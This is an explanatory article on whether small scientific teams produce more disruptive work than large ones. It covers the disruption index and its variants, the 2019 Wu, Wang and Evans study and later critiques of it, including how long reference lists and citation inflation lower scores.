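# Team size and the disruptiveness of scientific work

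## Teams, citations and the disruption index

Metascience uses data on papers, patents and grants to study how science works. One of its older questions is whether the size of a team changes the kind of science it produces. The answer matters to funders. John Walsh, who studies science and innovation from a sociological angle, wrote in The Conversation that a funder can give a lot of money to one large project or give many people modest sums to work on different things. Funders of AI safety research face a similar choice between one large laboratory and many small groups. Funders could decide on cost if big and small teams did the same work at different speeds, but if they do different work, a funder who backs only one size will get less of what the other produces.

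In *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (2019), Wu, Wang and Evans reported that small teams tended to open new directions and large teams to extend existing ones, across more than 65 million papers, patents and software products. In the University of Chicago's *Bigger teams aren’t always better in science and tech*, James Evans advised funders to act like venture capitalists rather than big banks, spreading money over many small, largely unconnected efforts and accepting that most will fail. Jason Owen-Smith, a sociologist who helped invent the disruption index, the score used in the study, said in The Scientist that science needs both small and large teams. Other researchers doubt that the difference exists, and most of their objections concern the index.

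### How teams have grown, and what counts as a team

Scientific teams grew steadily through the second half of the twentieth century. Wuchty, Jones and Uzzi found in *The Increasing Dominance of Teams in Production of Knowledge* (2007) that the average number of authors on a science paper rose from 1.9 to 3.5 over 45 years. Their data covered 19.9 million papers and 2.1 million patents. Larger and more expensive experiments can't fully explain the growth, because the trend was just as strong in the social sciences, where equipment matters much less. Teams wrote 17.5% of social science papers in 1955 and 51.5% in 2000, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Presidential Column*. More recently, *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (Huang and Xie, preprint, October 2026) describes average team size as having risen steadily across fields.

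In these studies, "team size" means the number of authors on a paper or inventors on a patent, not the headcount of a laboratory. A research group is the people who work under one leader, and an organisation employs one or more such groups. The sizes of the team, the group and the organisation can be very different. A group of thirty people may publish mostly two-author papers, and a paper with 200 authors may draw on twenty organisations, none of which has a large group on the project. A finding about author counts is therefore, at best, indirect evidence about how big a laboratory or a grant should be.

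### What citation counts leave out

Researchers usually measure a paper's influence by counting the later papers that cite it. The count indicates how much others used the paper, but not how they used it.

Wu and colleagues illustrate the gap with two physics papers that collected similar numbers of citations. A 1987 paper by Bak, Tang and Wiesenfeld introduced self-organised criticality, a model of how some systems drift into a critical state without being tuned. A 1995 paper by Davis and colleagues reported the creation of a Bose–Einstein condensate, a state of matter predicted seventy years before, in a gas of sodium atoms. Wolfgang Ketterle received a Nobel Prize for that work in 2001. Most later papers that cite the 1987 paper don't cite its references, while those that cite the 1995 paper almost always also cite the papers by Bose and Einstein behind it. The citation totals don't show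 that the 1987 paper started a line of research and the 1995 paper completed one.

People who study patents had faced the same problem. Funk and Owen-Smith (2017), in *A Dynamic Network Measure of Technological Change*, contrast recombinant DNA, which broke with the older practice of finding drugs by mass screening, with a series of lucrative improvements to gasoline manufacturing, each of which built on earlier ones. They applied their new index to a dispute about American universities. Since 1980 a federal law has let universities patent inventions made with public money, and critics worried that commercial ties would pull campuses towards narrow work that suited industry. Citation counts could not settle the dispute, because both industrial and public funding were associated with more highly cited patents. Funk and Owen-Smith found that campuses with more federal research money tended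 to produce patents that displaced earlier technology, while campuses with deeper commercial ties tended to produce patents that reinforced it.

### Building the index

The disruption index is based on what later inventors cite. If an invention breaks with the past, people who build on it should have little reason to cite its predecessors. If it strengthens an existing technology, they should cite it along with its predecessors. Patents suit this reasoning well because American applicants must cite relevant earlier inventions and have legal reasons to do so accurately. Leaving one out can invalidate the patent, and padding the list weakens it. The reference lists of scientific papers are under no comparable constraint, although most uses of the index now concern papers.

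To score a paper (the focal paper), one collects every later paper that cites it or cites anything in its reference list, and sorts them into three counts:

- N_F, the papers that cite the focal paper and none of its references;
- N_B, the papers that cite the focal paper and at least one of its references;
- N_R, the papers that cite at least one of its references but not the focal paper.

The disruption index is then

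D = (N_F − N_B) / (N_F + N_B + N_R)

Funk and Owen-Smith wrote the index a little differently, as an average over the later patents. A later patent scores +1 if it cites only the focal patent, −1 if it cites both the focal patent and a predecessor, and 0 if it cites only a predecessor. In one of their illustrations, six later patents score 0, −1, 1, 1, −1 and 1, for an average of 1/6, or about 0.17. The formula with the three counts gives the same result, (3 − 2)/6.

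A score of +1 means that every later paper in the collection cites the focal paper but none of its references. A score of −1 means that every one cites both the focal paper and at least one of its references. Researchers call papers with positive scores disruptive and papers with negative scores developmental, or consolidating. A score of zero can mean either that N_F and N_B are equal, so the paper displaced and reinforced earlier work equally, or that later papers cite its references but never the paper itself. D has no value when nobody cites either, as happened for 2.8% of the 2.9 million patents that Funk and Owen-Smith scored five years after issue. If a database entry lists no references, N_B and N_R are both zero and a single citation produces a score of +1, which matters a good deal for claims about long-run decline.

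Suppose a hypothetical paper has 15 citations. Ten of the citing papers cite none of its references and five cite some of them, while another 35 papers cite its references but not the paper itself. Then N_F = 10, N_B = 5, N_R = 35, and D = (10 − 5)/50 = 0.10. Although twice as many papers cite it without its references as with them, its score is only 0.10 out of a maximum of 1, because the 35 papers in N_R increase the denominator but not the numerator.

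D also does not measure how heavily a paper is cited. When N_B and N_R are both zero, a paper scores +1 whether it has six citations or six thousand. To account for this, Funk and Owen-Smith proposed a second version, mCD, which multiplies D by the number of citations to the focal paper. Nearly all later work on team size uses plain D.

### Two famous scores

In a 2023 study of collaboration over distance, Lin, Frey and Wu reported D for two landmark biology papers. Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.96, in the top 1% of papers. The 2001 paper by the International Human Genome Sequencing Consortium scores −0.017, in the bottom 6%.

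The DNA paper's D of 0.96 means that at least 96% of the later papers in the collection cite Watson and Crick and none of their references. The genome paper's score of −0.017 is harder to interpret, because it is almost exactly in the middle of the scale from −1 to +1 and looks extreme only in comparison with other papers' scores.

In the preprint *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024) object to comparing the DNA paper with the genome paper. The DNA paper had two authors and six references. The genome paper had more than 200 authors and 452 references, and each reference added its own citing papers to N_R. This is the simplest of several reasons that long reference lists lower scores. The pair illustrates how the index treats two very different citation records, but the comparison can't separate the effects of the number of authors,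 the length of the reference list and the era, because all three differed.

### Citation windows

A paper's score can change over time because each new citation changes one of the counts used to calculate it. A paper from 1970 has had forty more years to accumulate citations than one from 2010, so researchers usually count only citations made within a fixed window after publication. The most common window is five years, and the resulting score is often called CD5.

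A short citation window allows scores for recent work but may close before a field has absorbed the paper, while a long one rules out anything recent. Leibel, Tekles and colleagues, in *Is groundbreaking research disruptive?*, a 2026 article in *Quantitative Science Studies*, repeat a recommendation of at least three years and use five, the most their data allowed for papers from 2018. The choice matters less if scores settle quickly. Wu, Wang and Evans (2017), in *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*, the preprint of the 2019 study, found a correlation of 0.78 between papers' scores after five years and after fifty. This is fairly strong, but it leaves about 40% of the variation in fifty-year scores unexplained.

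### Why most scores lie near zero

Like most disruption scores, the genome paper's −0.017 is close to zero. In Leibel and colleagues' sample of 1,214 papers, the middle half of the scores fell between −0.005 and 0, and none was above 0.17 or below −0.15. They note that other data sets show the same concentration.

The cause is N_R. Most papers cite at least a few well-known works, which continue to collect citations from papers that don't cite the focal paper. If the hypothetical paper above had cited one more famous article, N_R might have been 350 instead of 35, and D would have dropped from 0.10 to 0.014 with no change in how later papers cited it. Extreme scores require a small N_R, so they go mostly to papers whose references few other papers cite.

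D scores are crowded closely together, which makes them hard to plot or compare. Wu and colleagues therefore ranked about 24 million papers by D and reported each paper's percentile. A score of zero falls at the 70th percentile because far more papers have negative scores (16.3 million) than positive ones (6.4 million).

Ranking papers by D preserves their order but not the distances between them. Most papers have a D near zero, where a tiny change moves a paper past millions of others. In one of Wu and colleagues' comparisons, review articles had an average D of −0.0009, at the 46th percentile, and the research articles they reviewed had an average of 0.0008, at the 77th. A difference of 0.0017 on a scale from −1 to 1 thus became 31 percentile points.

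Petersen and colleagues complain that this makes very small raw differences look considerable. The small-team advantage does look slight in raw scores. In the 2017 preprint, each additional author was associated with a drop in D of 0.00027, so ten more authors would correspond to a drop of less than 0.003. According to the preprint, the coefficient is small because scores cluster around zero.

This complaint is partly right. D has no natural unit, so a difference of 0.0017 is not necessarily trivial, and ranks are a normal way to handle a variable when most of its values fall in a narrow range. But a shift of 31 percentile points is a large effect only if the order of papers within that range is informative about how they changed their fields. If the order mostly reflects which references happened to be popular, the shift is mostly noise or bias. Most of the early evidence for the index came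 from papers at the far ends of the distribution.

### Variants of D

Since N_R does so much of the work, the simplest repair is to leave it out:

D without N_R = (N_F − N_B) / (N_F + N_B)

Petersen and colleagues show that D equals the version without N_R, divided by 1 + R, where R is N_R divided by the number of papers that cite the focal paper, N_F + N_B. For the hypothetical paper, the shorter formula gives 5/15, or 0.33, and R is 35/15, or 2.33, so D is 0.33 divided by 3.33, or 0.10. N_R can only shrink a score towards zero and cannot change its sign, so a paper that is disruptive on one version is disruptive on the other. The ranking of papers can change, however, because two papers with the same split between N_F and N_B may have very different values of R.

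There is an argument for keeping N_R. Leibel and colleagues point out that papers in N_R are a sign of continuity, since they connect new research directly to work that came before the focal paper. If a paper had made its predecessors obsolete, few people should still be citing those predecessors by themselves, and dropping N_R discards that evidence. Wu and colleagues also had an empirical reason. In the preprint they tested D against three alternatives, including the share N_F/(N_F + N_B). That share was about as stable between five and fifty years as D was (a correlation of 0.80), but only D was significantly related to late bursts of citations, which occur when readers ignore a paper at first and rediscover it later.

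Another fix, called DI5, keeps N_R but changes N_B. It counts a paper in N_B only if it cites at least five of the focal paper's references, so a single shared citation to a famous article no longer counts as evidence that the focal paper is developmental. Wu and colleagues also tried excluding self-citations and counting only popular references.

The table applies the main versions of the index to the hypothetical paper, assuming that only one of its five N_B papers cites five or more of its references.

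| Version | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| D | (10 − 5) / 50 | 0.10 |
| D without N_R | (10 − 5) / 15 | 0.33 |
| Share of citing papers that cite it alone | 10 / 15 | 0.67 |
| DI5 | (10 − 1) / (10 + 1 + 35) | 0.20 |
| mCD | 15 × 0.10 | 1.5 |

The scores in the table are not comparable because their scales differ (the share runs from 0 to 1, and mCD has no upper limit). A study that switches versions of the index has to compare rankings or trends instead.

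More radical replacements for D appeared in 2026. Huang and Xie score a paper against one reference at a time and average the results. *Machine learning rewrites the rules for measuring scientific disruption* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) describes a *Science Advances* study that gives each paper two positions in a map of the whole citation network, one for the research it builds on and one for the research it inspires. The researchers argue that D, which depends only on a paper's immediate neighbours, is unreliable when several people make the same discovery at once. This is true in at least one case. If one of two simultaneous papers cites the other, every later paper that cites both counts toward the citing paper's N_B.

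### Does D match expert judgement?

Most of the early evidence that the disruption index (D) measures disruption came from the 2019 study. Wu and colleagues asked 20 scholars, at ten research institutions in five countries, to name papers that had disrupted their fields and papers that had developed them. The 104 papers that the scholars called disruptive had an average D of 0.215, in the top 2% of all papers. The 86 that they called developing averaged −0.011, in the bottom 13%. The area under the curve was 0.83, which means that if one draws a paper at random from each list, the disruptive one will have the higher D about 83% of the time (chance would give 50%).

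The survey was small, and before asking for nominations, the interviewers showed each scholar the self-organised criticality paper and the condensate paper as examples of the two categories. Wu and colleagues use the same papers to explain the index, with scores of 0.86 and −0.58. The scholars therefore learned roughly the distinction that D is meant to measure before they answered. Their answers are decent evidence that the formula captures that distinction in clear cases, but much weaker evidence that it finds what scientists would call a breakthrough without prompting.

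Wu and colleagues found that 877 papers that earned a Nobel Prize in physics, chemistry or medicine between 1902 and 2009 had an average D of 0.10, again in the top 2%. In *Nobel-Prize-winning papers are significantly more highly-cited but not more disruptive*, Wei, Zhao and colleagues (2020) compared 557 prize-winning papers with the same number of other papers from the same journal issues. They found that the prize papers had significantly more citations but were no more disruptive. The later result deserves more weight on this point because matching by issue holds the journal and date fixed, which is a stricter comparison than ranking prize papers against the whole literature.

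In other early checks, papers that name an earlier scientist in the title, such as those on "Bose–Einstein" condensation, had a slightly negative average score. Words such as "introduce" and "change" were more common in the titles of disruptive papers, and "confirm" and "endorse" in those of developmental ones. Review articles scored lower than the research they reviewed, but this check is less reliable than the others. Leibel and colleagues removed reviews from their own sample because authors often cite a review in place of the original papers, which can give a summary a high score.

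Leibel and colleagues survey later tests and report that the relation between D and expert opinion varies in strength, and even in sign, from study to study. In some samples, D rises with experts' ratings of novelty. In others, it fails to identify the discoveries that the magazine *Science* names as breakthroughs. Two bibliometricians who read the highest-scoring papers in the journal *Scientometrics* judged that most were not landmarks.

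Leibel and colleagues ran their own test by surveying researchers at Norwegian institutions, who rated papers they had published between 2015 and 2018 and said which ones they considered groundbreaking. The analysis compared each author's papers with one another, because some people rate their own work more generously than others, and controlled for field, year, type of contribution and number of references. The groundbreaking papers had slightly lower D than the rest, a statistically significant difference, while DI5 showed no reliable relation to the ratings. Leibel and colleagues acknowledge that authors may be poor judges of their own papers. The survey also deliberately left "groundbreaking" undefined.

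Breakthroughs and disruptions may also be mostly different things. Leibel and colleagues cite a classification of 335 articles behind *Science*'s annual breakthroughs, in which 77% answered a known question in a way that fitted existing theory and only 11% challenged the earlier literature. An index that separates papers that displace earlier work from those that extend it would miss most of these articles, however well it worked. In a column in the Taipei Times (2023), Russell Funk called citations "noisy data" and agreed that people should not confuse disruption with importance. His example was LIGO, which was not disruptive by his definition. The observatory announced the detection of gravitational waves in 2016, a century after Einstein predicted them.

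## What the 2019 study found about large and small teams

Lingfei Wu, the lead author of the 2019 study, lists four main versions of the paper on his project page, *Small Teams Disrupt*: two submissions to *Science*, the first in August 2017; a submission to *Nature* in April 2018; and the article *Nature* published in February 2019. The 2017 preprint and the published article agree on the main result but word some figures differently.

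### Papers, patents and software

The published study covers more than 65 million works, made up of 44 million journal articles, 5 million American patents and 16 million software projects. The articles come from the Web of Science, an index of scholarly journals, and date back to 1900, but the main results use only the 42 million published from 1954 on. The patents date from 1976 to 2014. The software projects date from 2011 to 2014 and come from GitHub, a website for sharing and editing code. The preprint gives a total of "more than 50 million" works, but its itemised counts add up to about 64.6 million, so the two versions describe nearly the same data.

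Far fewer works received a disruption score. The main results leave out the papers with no citations, which were about a third of the total. For patents, Wu and colleagues used only the citations that applicants added, which American records have marked separately since 2001. This left 1.3 million patents in the preprint. The software network contained 26,900 of the 16 million projects. Most of the evidence therefore concerns papers.

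Software projects don't have reference lists, so in place of citations Wu and colleagues used forking, which on GitHub means copying someone else's project to build on it. They counted project A as citing project B if a core member of A forked B between that person's first and last edits to A. Core members were contributors who made more edits than the project's average per contributor. If one person made 91 edits to a project and nine others made one each, the average would be ten and the project would have one core member.

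The software results agree with the others but add little support. A fork is a looser link than a citation, because programmers can copy code that has nothing to do with the project they are working on. The software scores also hardly vary. In the preprint, 69% of projects had a D of exactly 1, so Wu and colleagues could not identify a top 5% and instead used every project with the maximum score.

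### How far disruption fell

In all three data sets, larger teams received slightly more citations and had lower D. According to the preprint, disruption fell by 70% for papers, 30% for patents and 50% for software as teams grew from one member to fifty. Times Higher Education's *Small research teams produce ‘riskier, more disruptive science’* (2019) describes the fall for papers as 70 percentage points, which fits the analysis better because Wu and colleagues plotted percentiles. A fall of 70 percentiles can correspond to a small change in raw D.

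In the preprint, teams of one to ten wrote 98% of non-review papers, so we can learn little about most research by comparing one author with fifty. But the decline also appeared among small teams, and John Walsh told The Conversation that he found the effect between one and ten people interesting.

Wu and colleagues also looked at the most cited and most disruptive papers. A solo author was as likely as a team of five to write a paper in the top 5% by citations, but 72% more likely to write one in the top 5% by D. Teams of ten were 50% more likely than smaller teams to write a highly cited paper, but their papers were very unlikely to be among the most disruptive. The preprint gives the same figures as accounts of the published article by Times Higher Education and by Physics World's *Avoid large groups to be a disruptive scientist* (2019).

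| Result | 2017 preprint | 2019 article |
|---|---|---|
| Solo authors against teams of five, chance of a paper in the top 5% by D | 72% higher | 72% higher |
| Teams of ten against smaller teams, chance of a paper in the top 5% by citations | 50% higher | 50% higher |
| Fall in papers' disruption from one to fifty authors | 70% | 70 percentage points |
| Part of the effect that remains within the same author | nearly two thirds | "most of the effect" |

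The 72% is a relative difference between two small probabilities. If 5% of five-author papers were in the top group, 8.6% of solo papers would be. A funder who backed a solo researcher on this evidence would have a somewhat better chance of getting a top-group paper, but that result would still be unlikely.

The decline in disruption with team size was steeper among highly cited papers than among the rest. This suggests that the small-team advantage does not come from obscure papers, even though a paper with one citation can easily get an extreme score. Huang and Xie also find a decline in raw D in newer data, although they attribute it to the longer reference lists of large teams. Lin, Yang and Wu (2026) reject that explanation in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*, another preprint.

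### What the study controlled for

*Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index* (Lin, Li and Wu, 2025) lists thirteen checks from the 2019 article. Wu and colleagues split the papers by citation impact, discipline, decade and journal, and varied the citation window. They also separated reviews from the articles they reviewed and theoretical papers from methodological ones, and tried five other definitions of disruption. In every check, disruption fell as team size grew.

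They also removed self-citations, defined as citations between papers that share at least one author. These made up 10.2% of 616 million citations. Self-citations alone could have produced the pattern, because ten authors will write more later papers than one author, and those papers will probably cite much of the same background literature. Each self-citing paper that does so adds to N_B and lowers D.

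In the preprint, Wu and colleagues fitted a line relating team size to disruption within each of 10,907 journals. The slope was negative in 86% of them, and in 91% of those with more than 3,000 articles. Comparing papers within a journal removes many differences in subject and prestige, so these results are good evidence that the pattern isn't just a difference between fields such as mathematics and particle physics.

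The patent result was less secure because it depended on which citations Wu and colleagues used. American patents contain citations from applicants and from the examiners who review the applications. In a comparison for 2009, D fell with team size when they used applicants' citations and rose when they used examiners' citations. They argue that applicants cite the technologies they built on, whereas examiners cite competing technologies. That is a reasonable ground for preferring applicants' citations, and it matches the reasoning behind the index.

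The thirteen checks don't include the length of a paper's reference list. Most of the later dispute over the 2019 study is about that omission.

### The same author in teams of different sizes

People who like working alone may do different science from people who join large collaborations. Wu and colleagues therefore compared papers by the same researcher, to separate the effect of the person from the effect of the team. The preprint used 2 million papers by 88,863 researchers with Google Scholar profiles. For the published article, they extended the comparison to 38 million authors, whom they had to distinguish by name.

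For each researcher in the preprint, they averaged D over all the papers written in teams of a given size. They then estimated two regressions. The first pooled everyone, so it picked up differences between researchers as well as differences between one researcher's papers. This is the regression that gave the drop of 0.00027 per additional author. The second measured every score and team size against the researcher's own average:

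D_ir − D̄_i = α + β(m_ir − m̄_i) + ε_ir

Here D_ir is researcher i's average score in the r-th smallest team size that the researcher worked in, m_ir is that team size, D̄_i and m̄_i are the researcher's own averages, and ε_ir is the error. The regression uses only departures from each researcher's own averages, which removes differences in how disruptive researchers are on average. The slope β was −0.00018, two thirds of the first estimate. Wu and colleagues concluded that about a third of the effect came from different scientists doing different kinds of science and that the rest occurred within individual careers.

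They then added each paper's topic to both regressions. A small neural network, trained on 100,000 titles and abstracts, turned each paper's text into a list of 100 numbers, so that papers on similar subjects had similar lists. The slopes were then −0.00022 and −0.00017. The second is still 63% of the original 0.00027.

The preprint describes the two thirds as a share of the "total variation in disruption", but it is the ratio of two slopes. Team size accounts for little of the variation in D. A paper's topic predicts D much better, and adding topics to the model improved its fit tenfold.

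Wu and colleagues averaged each researcher's scores by team size, so one paper with forty authors counts as much as the average of twenty papers with three authors. Very large teams also strongly affect the slope of a fitted straight line. The average slope may therefore not be a good guide to what happens when a team of three becomes a team of four, although Evans told Times Higher Education that a researcher who adds one more person will typically see a difference.

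The within-author comparison rules out the explanation that original people prefer small teams. It also controls for anything else about a researcher that stays the same over a career, such as training or talent. Anita Woolley, who studies teamwork at Carnegie Mellon University, told The Scientist that she found it "pretty compelling" that the effect survived the controls.

The comparison can't rule out differences between projects as an explanation. A physicist may write a theoretical paper alone and then join forty colleagues to test a prediction. The first paper might score higher because it is theoretical, while the second had a large team because the experiment needed one. Topic controls only partly address this, since the two papers could have very similar abstracts, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their control may miss detailed differences between an author's projects. The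 comparison also doesn't account for changes over a career, such as a researcher taking on both larger teams and safer problems with age.

Mirta Galesic of the Santa Fe Institute suggested a related possibility in The Conversation. An unusual idea may begin with a few people and attract more money and scientists only if it survives early scrutiny. Small teams would then write the disruptive papers and large teams the developmental ones because they work on the idea at different stages, and cutting a large team down would not make its work more disruptive. Showing that size itself causes the differences would require something close to random assignment of people or projects to teams of different sizes. Scientific American's *If You Want Creative Solutions, Keep Your Team Small* therefore goes further than the evidence allows when it attributes the differences to size.

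### What small and large teams cite

Wu and colleagues also compared the work that teams cite, measuring the average age of each paper's references and the median number of citations to those references. Solo authors and small teams cited older, less-cited work. References became steadily more recent and more highly cited as team size increased.

In the preprint's model of papers from 2010, the expected age of a reference is proportional to team size raised to the power −0.07, so the references of a ten-author paper are expected to be about 15% younger than those of a solo paper. The difference in popularity is larger. On the fitted curve for five-year-old references, the expected number of citations to a reference rises from 3.5 for a solo author to about 8.2 for a team of ten.

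Wu and colleagues point out that this can't be because large teams know less of the older literature, since more people should together know more of it. According to the University of Chicago release, the difference in disruption appeared to come mainly from how small and large teams treat the history of their field.

Citing obscure references also raises a paper's score mechanically, because few later papers cite those references, which keeps N_R and N_B small. On *Small Teams Disrupt*, Wu describes disruption as a paper eclipsing its references, and obscure references are easier to eclipse. He recalls that this picture led him to expect small teams to cite older and less visible work before the data confirmed it. The finding about references is therefore not independent confirmation that small teams' work is more disruptive.

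The preprint also measures novelty without using D, by how unusual the combinations of journals in a paper's reference list are. Novelty rose with team size up to about eight authors and then fell sharply, and at twenty authors it was a third of the level for solo authors. Wu and colleagues suggest that a wide range of members helps a team find distant ideas, but that such ideas are more likely to be published when a few people have them in common.

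### Delayed recognition

Papers by small teams also took longer to be recognized. Wu and colleagues measured the delay with the "sleeping beauty" index, which is high if readers ignore a paper for years before a burst of citations, zero if citations grow in a straight line, and negative if citations come early and then fade. In the preprint, papers by one or two authors had an average index four times that of papers by ten.

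Disruptive papers are generally riskier. Five years after publication, they were more likely than developmental papers to be among the least cited 10% and less likely to be among the most cited 1%. They became more likely to be among the most cited 1% after twenty years or more, but their higher risk of being among the least cited faded only after about forty. The correlation between D and citations was negative in the first ten years and positive later. A funder who judges grants by citations after five years would therefore tend to rate disruptive work lower.

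According to the published abstract, however, contributions by smaller teams "succeed further into the future—if at all". Some of the neglected papers were not useful to other researchers.

Large teams may eventually build on successful work by small teams, which Wu and colleagues call a ripple effect. They selected 2,640 papers by three or fewer authors that were in the top 1% both for delay and for citations. The share of citations to these papers that came from teams of more than three rose steadily over time. The ripple effect fits Galesic's account of how ideas grow. But the average paper had 2 authors in 1954 and 5.5 in 2014, so the share of citations from larger teams would probably have risen for almost any old paper.

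### Small teams with grants

In the preprint, Wu and colleagues compared 2.7 million papers from 2008 to 2012 that acknowledged funding with 2.2 million unfunded papers from the same journals and years. The funders included the US National Science Foundation, its Chinese counterpart, the European Research Council, and the main German and Japanese research agencies. Small teams with grants were no more disruptive than large teams, and Evans told Times Higher Education that this finding surprised him most. The supplement contains the stronger claim that funded small teams were less disruptive than funded large ones, and much less disruptive than unfunded research.

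Wu and colleagues offer three possible reasons. Reviewers may prefer safe proposals, applicants may write safe proposals because they expect reviewers to prefer them, or a small team may lose its freedom to change direction once it has to account for a plan. Evans favoured the first, telling Times Higher Education that funding probably runs through a conservative process that doesn't value the risk small teams offer.

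The data can't show which of these reasons apply. Another possible reason is that projects that need grants differ from projects that don't. An experiment that costs a million dollars usually follows up something that already looks promising, whereas a theoretical paper can come from someone with a salary and spare time. The two groups may therefore contain different kinds of work, even though their journals and years are the same.

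Another weakness of the comparison between small and large funded teams is that the papers had between two and six years to collect citations, because the data ended in 2014. Lin, Li and Wu argue that such short windows understate the disruptiveness of small teams, and that the small-team advantage becomes clear only after about ten years. If so, timing may explain some of the missing advantage among funded teams. The comparison between funded and unfunded papers is less affected by this problem, since both groups had equally short windows.

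### Engineering and computing

In the preprint, the small-team advantage held in about 90% of disciplines. The only consistent exceptions were fields such as engineering and computer and information technology, where researchers publish their main results at conferences, while the Web of Science data covered only journals.

Because of this gap, a conference paper can't be a focal paper or a citing paper, so N_F, N_B and N_R all leave out much of what a computer scientist would consider the literature. The papers that remain may also be unusual. In the journal data on artificial intelligence, fewer than 1% of articles had more than six authors, too few to measure the effect of large teams without smoothing the curve.

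Wu and colleagues attribute the exception to the missing data. They may be right, but missing data could just as easily hide a real exception. On GitHub, D fell with team size across programming languages and project sizes, but this doesn't settle the question because software projects differ from research papers and most of the projects had the same score.

### The authors' advice to funders

In the abstract of the published article, Wu and colleagues call both small and large teams "essential to a flourishing ecology of science and technology" and recommend policies that support a diversity of team sizes. The University of Chicago release gives the Large Hadron Collider and the search for dark energy as examples of work so expensive that only a single huge collaboration can do it.

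Evans's advice to fund science like venture capital goes further. The argument is that if small teams produce more of the few most disruptive papers, and nobody can identify those papers in advance, a funder who backs many small teams is more likely to fund some of them.

If, as the result on grants suggests, small teams lose their advantage when they receive ordinary grants, a funder who splits the same budget into smaller grants but chooses them in the same way may gain nothing. Wu and colleagues warn in the preprint that directly sponsoring selected small groups may not be enough to preserve their benefits. A funder would have to change how it chooses projects and how closely it holds teams to their plans, and the study did not test these changes.

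Pierre Azoulay of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who was not involved in the study, drew a narrower lesson in Physics World. He wanted funders to stop offering grants that require collaboration, because he doubts they can engineer good collaborations. A funder could do this without believing that small teams are more disruptive, since it only lets researchers choose the size of their own teams.

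## How long reference lists lower the disruption score

A longer reference list can lower D even when the paper's contribution stays the same, and the 2019 study did not control for this. The hypothetical paper from earlier has N_F = 10, N_B = 5, N_R = 35 and D = 0.10. Suppose it had also cited one famous article, such as the standard source for a statistical test. Two of the ten papers in N_F also cite that article, so they move to N_B. Another 50 papers cite the article but not the hypothetical paper, so N_R rises from 35 to 85. D falls to (8 − 7)/100, or 0.01.

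| Case | N_F | N_B | N_R | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reference list | 10 | 5 | 35 | 0.10 |
| Only the two papers move | 8 | 7 | 35 | 0.02 |
| Only N_R grows | 10 | 5 | 85 | 0.05 |
| Both | 8 | 7 | 85 | 0.01 |

An extra reference can move a paper from N_F to N_B, which takes two off the numerator and always lowers D, but it can never move a paper the other way. A larger N_R shrinks the score towards zero, which lowers a positive score but raises a negative one. If the paper had started at −0.10, the 50 extra papers alone would have raised it to −0.05.

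Both effects appear in real data. Huang and Xie averaged D by number of references for 47 million papers in OpenAlex, an open database of publications. The average is highest at about five references, the shortest lists they included, and drops steeply from there. It turns negative at about 11, reaches its lowest point at about 30 and then levels off near zero.

### Why longer lists raise N_R

Recall that D is the version without N_R divided by 1 + R, where R = N_R / (N_F + N_B):

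D = [(N_F − N_B) / (N_F + N_B)] / (1 + R)

The numerator lies between −1 and 1, but R has no upper limit. A large enough R therefore brings the score close to zero, whatever the balance between N_F and N_B. In the example, the famous reference lowers the numerator from 0.33 to 0.07 and raises R from 2.33 to 5.67.

The formula also caps a paper's score at 1/(1 + R). For the 1953 DNA paper to score 0.96, the papers that cite only its references can number at most about 4% of those that cite the paper itself. That is possible with six references but hardly possible with the genome paper's 452, some of which are bound to be widely cited. If R were 50, even a paper whose citers never cited its references would score only 0.02. Petersen and colleagues object to comparing the two papers. They also point out that the remote collaboration study behind the comparison left reference and citation counts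 out of its regression, and controlled for time only by separating papers published before and after 2000.

R rises with the length of the reference list because each reference has its own citing papers. If a paper cites 40 works that are each cited about as often as it is, the papers citing those works may outnumber its own citing papers by up to 40 to one. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2023), in *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation*, make the same argument for the literature as a whole. If researchers publish n papers a year with r references each, N_R grows in proportion to n × r and N_F + N_B in proportion to n, so their ratio, R, is proportional to r. In their data, 29.5 million articles published between 1945 and 2012, R was well above 1 in nearly every year and grew roughly in line with the average length of reference lists.

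### Citation inflation

Petersen and colleagues call the yearly growth in the number of citations "citation inflation", by analogy with a government that prints money. In the Web of Science, the number of citations grows by about 5.1% a year and doubles every 13.6 years. Growth in the number of papers accounts for 3.3 percentage points of that increase, and longer reference lists account for 1.8. The average article cited 9 works in the 1960s and 23 in the 2000s. *Nature* has published about the same number of articles each year for the past 60 years, but their average number of references rose from 7 in 1970 to 51 in 2020.

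Highly cited papers also get more citations than they used to. A paper at the 99th percentile had about 55 citations in 1965 and 125 in 2005, so citing one now adds far more to N_R. Petersen and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary papers that differ only in how often others cite one of their references. The score is 0.69 when that reference is cited at a rate typical of the 1980s and 0.45 when the rate is typical of the 2000s.

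Citation inflation can distort comparisons between teams. Teams and reference lists have grown over the same decades, so pooling all years compares many small teams from when lists were short with many large teams from when they were long. Large teams may also write longer lists than small teams in the same period. Petersen and colleagues think they do, partly because large teams write longer papers and partly because they include more authors with earlier work to cite.

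The evidence for the second point is mixed. In Huang and Xie's figures for the 2010s, solo papers average 35.8 references, four-author papers 34.7 and papers with ten or more authors 43.1. In the 1990s the averages were 28.0, 24.0 and 27.9. Within a single decade, then, the average list gets longer with team size only above about four authors, and solo authors often cite more than small teams do. Across all years combined, however, solo papers are more common among the very shortest lists, where D is highest. Average list length is therefore a poor guide to how much reference lists distort the comparison between solo and five-author papers.

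### Simulated and shuffled networks

Petersen and colleagues built artificial literatures to test whether longer reference lists are enough to lower D. Each new paper cites an existing paper, with highly cited papers more likely to be selected, and copies some of that paper's references. These steps repeat until the new paper's list is full. The copying matters because a paper that cites both a work and one of that work's references adds to the work's N_B. The number of papers grows by 3.3% a year for 150 simulated years, and no paper is more original than any other.

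In simulations where every list had 25 references, the average D rose slowly. When lists started at 5 references and grew by 1.8% a year, the average fell about as far and as fast as it has in the real literature. Capping the lists at 25 after year 92 reversed the fall. Leaving N_R out of the index did not prevent the fall. A second set of simulations, in the 2024 preprint, gave the same result with lists capped at 34 references after year 108.

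These simulations show that longer reference lists alone can produce a decline in disruption scores as large as the one researchers have measured. They don't establish that longer lists caused the measured decline, because a real loss of originality could also have contributed. The simulations include no authors, so they are relevant to team size only to the extent that large and small teams write lists of different lengths.

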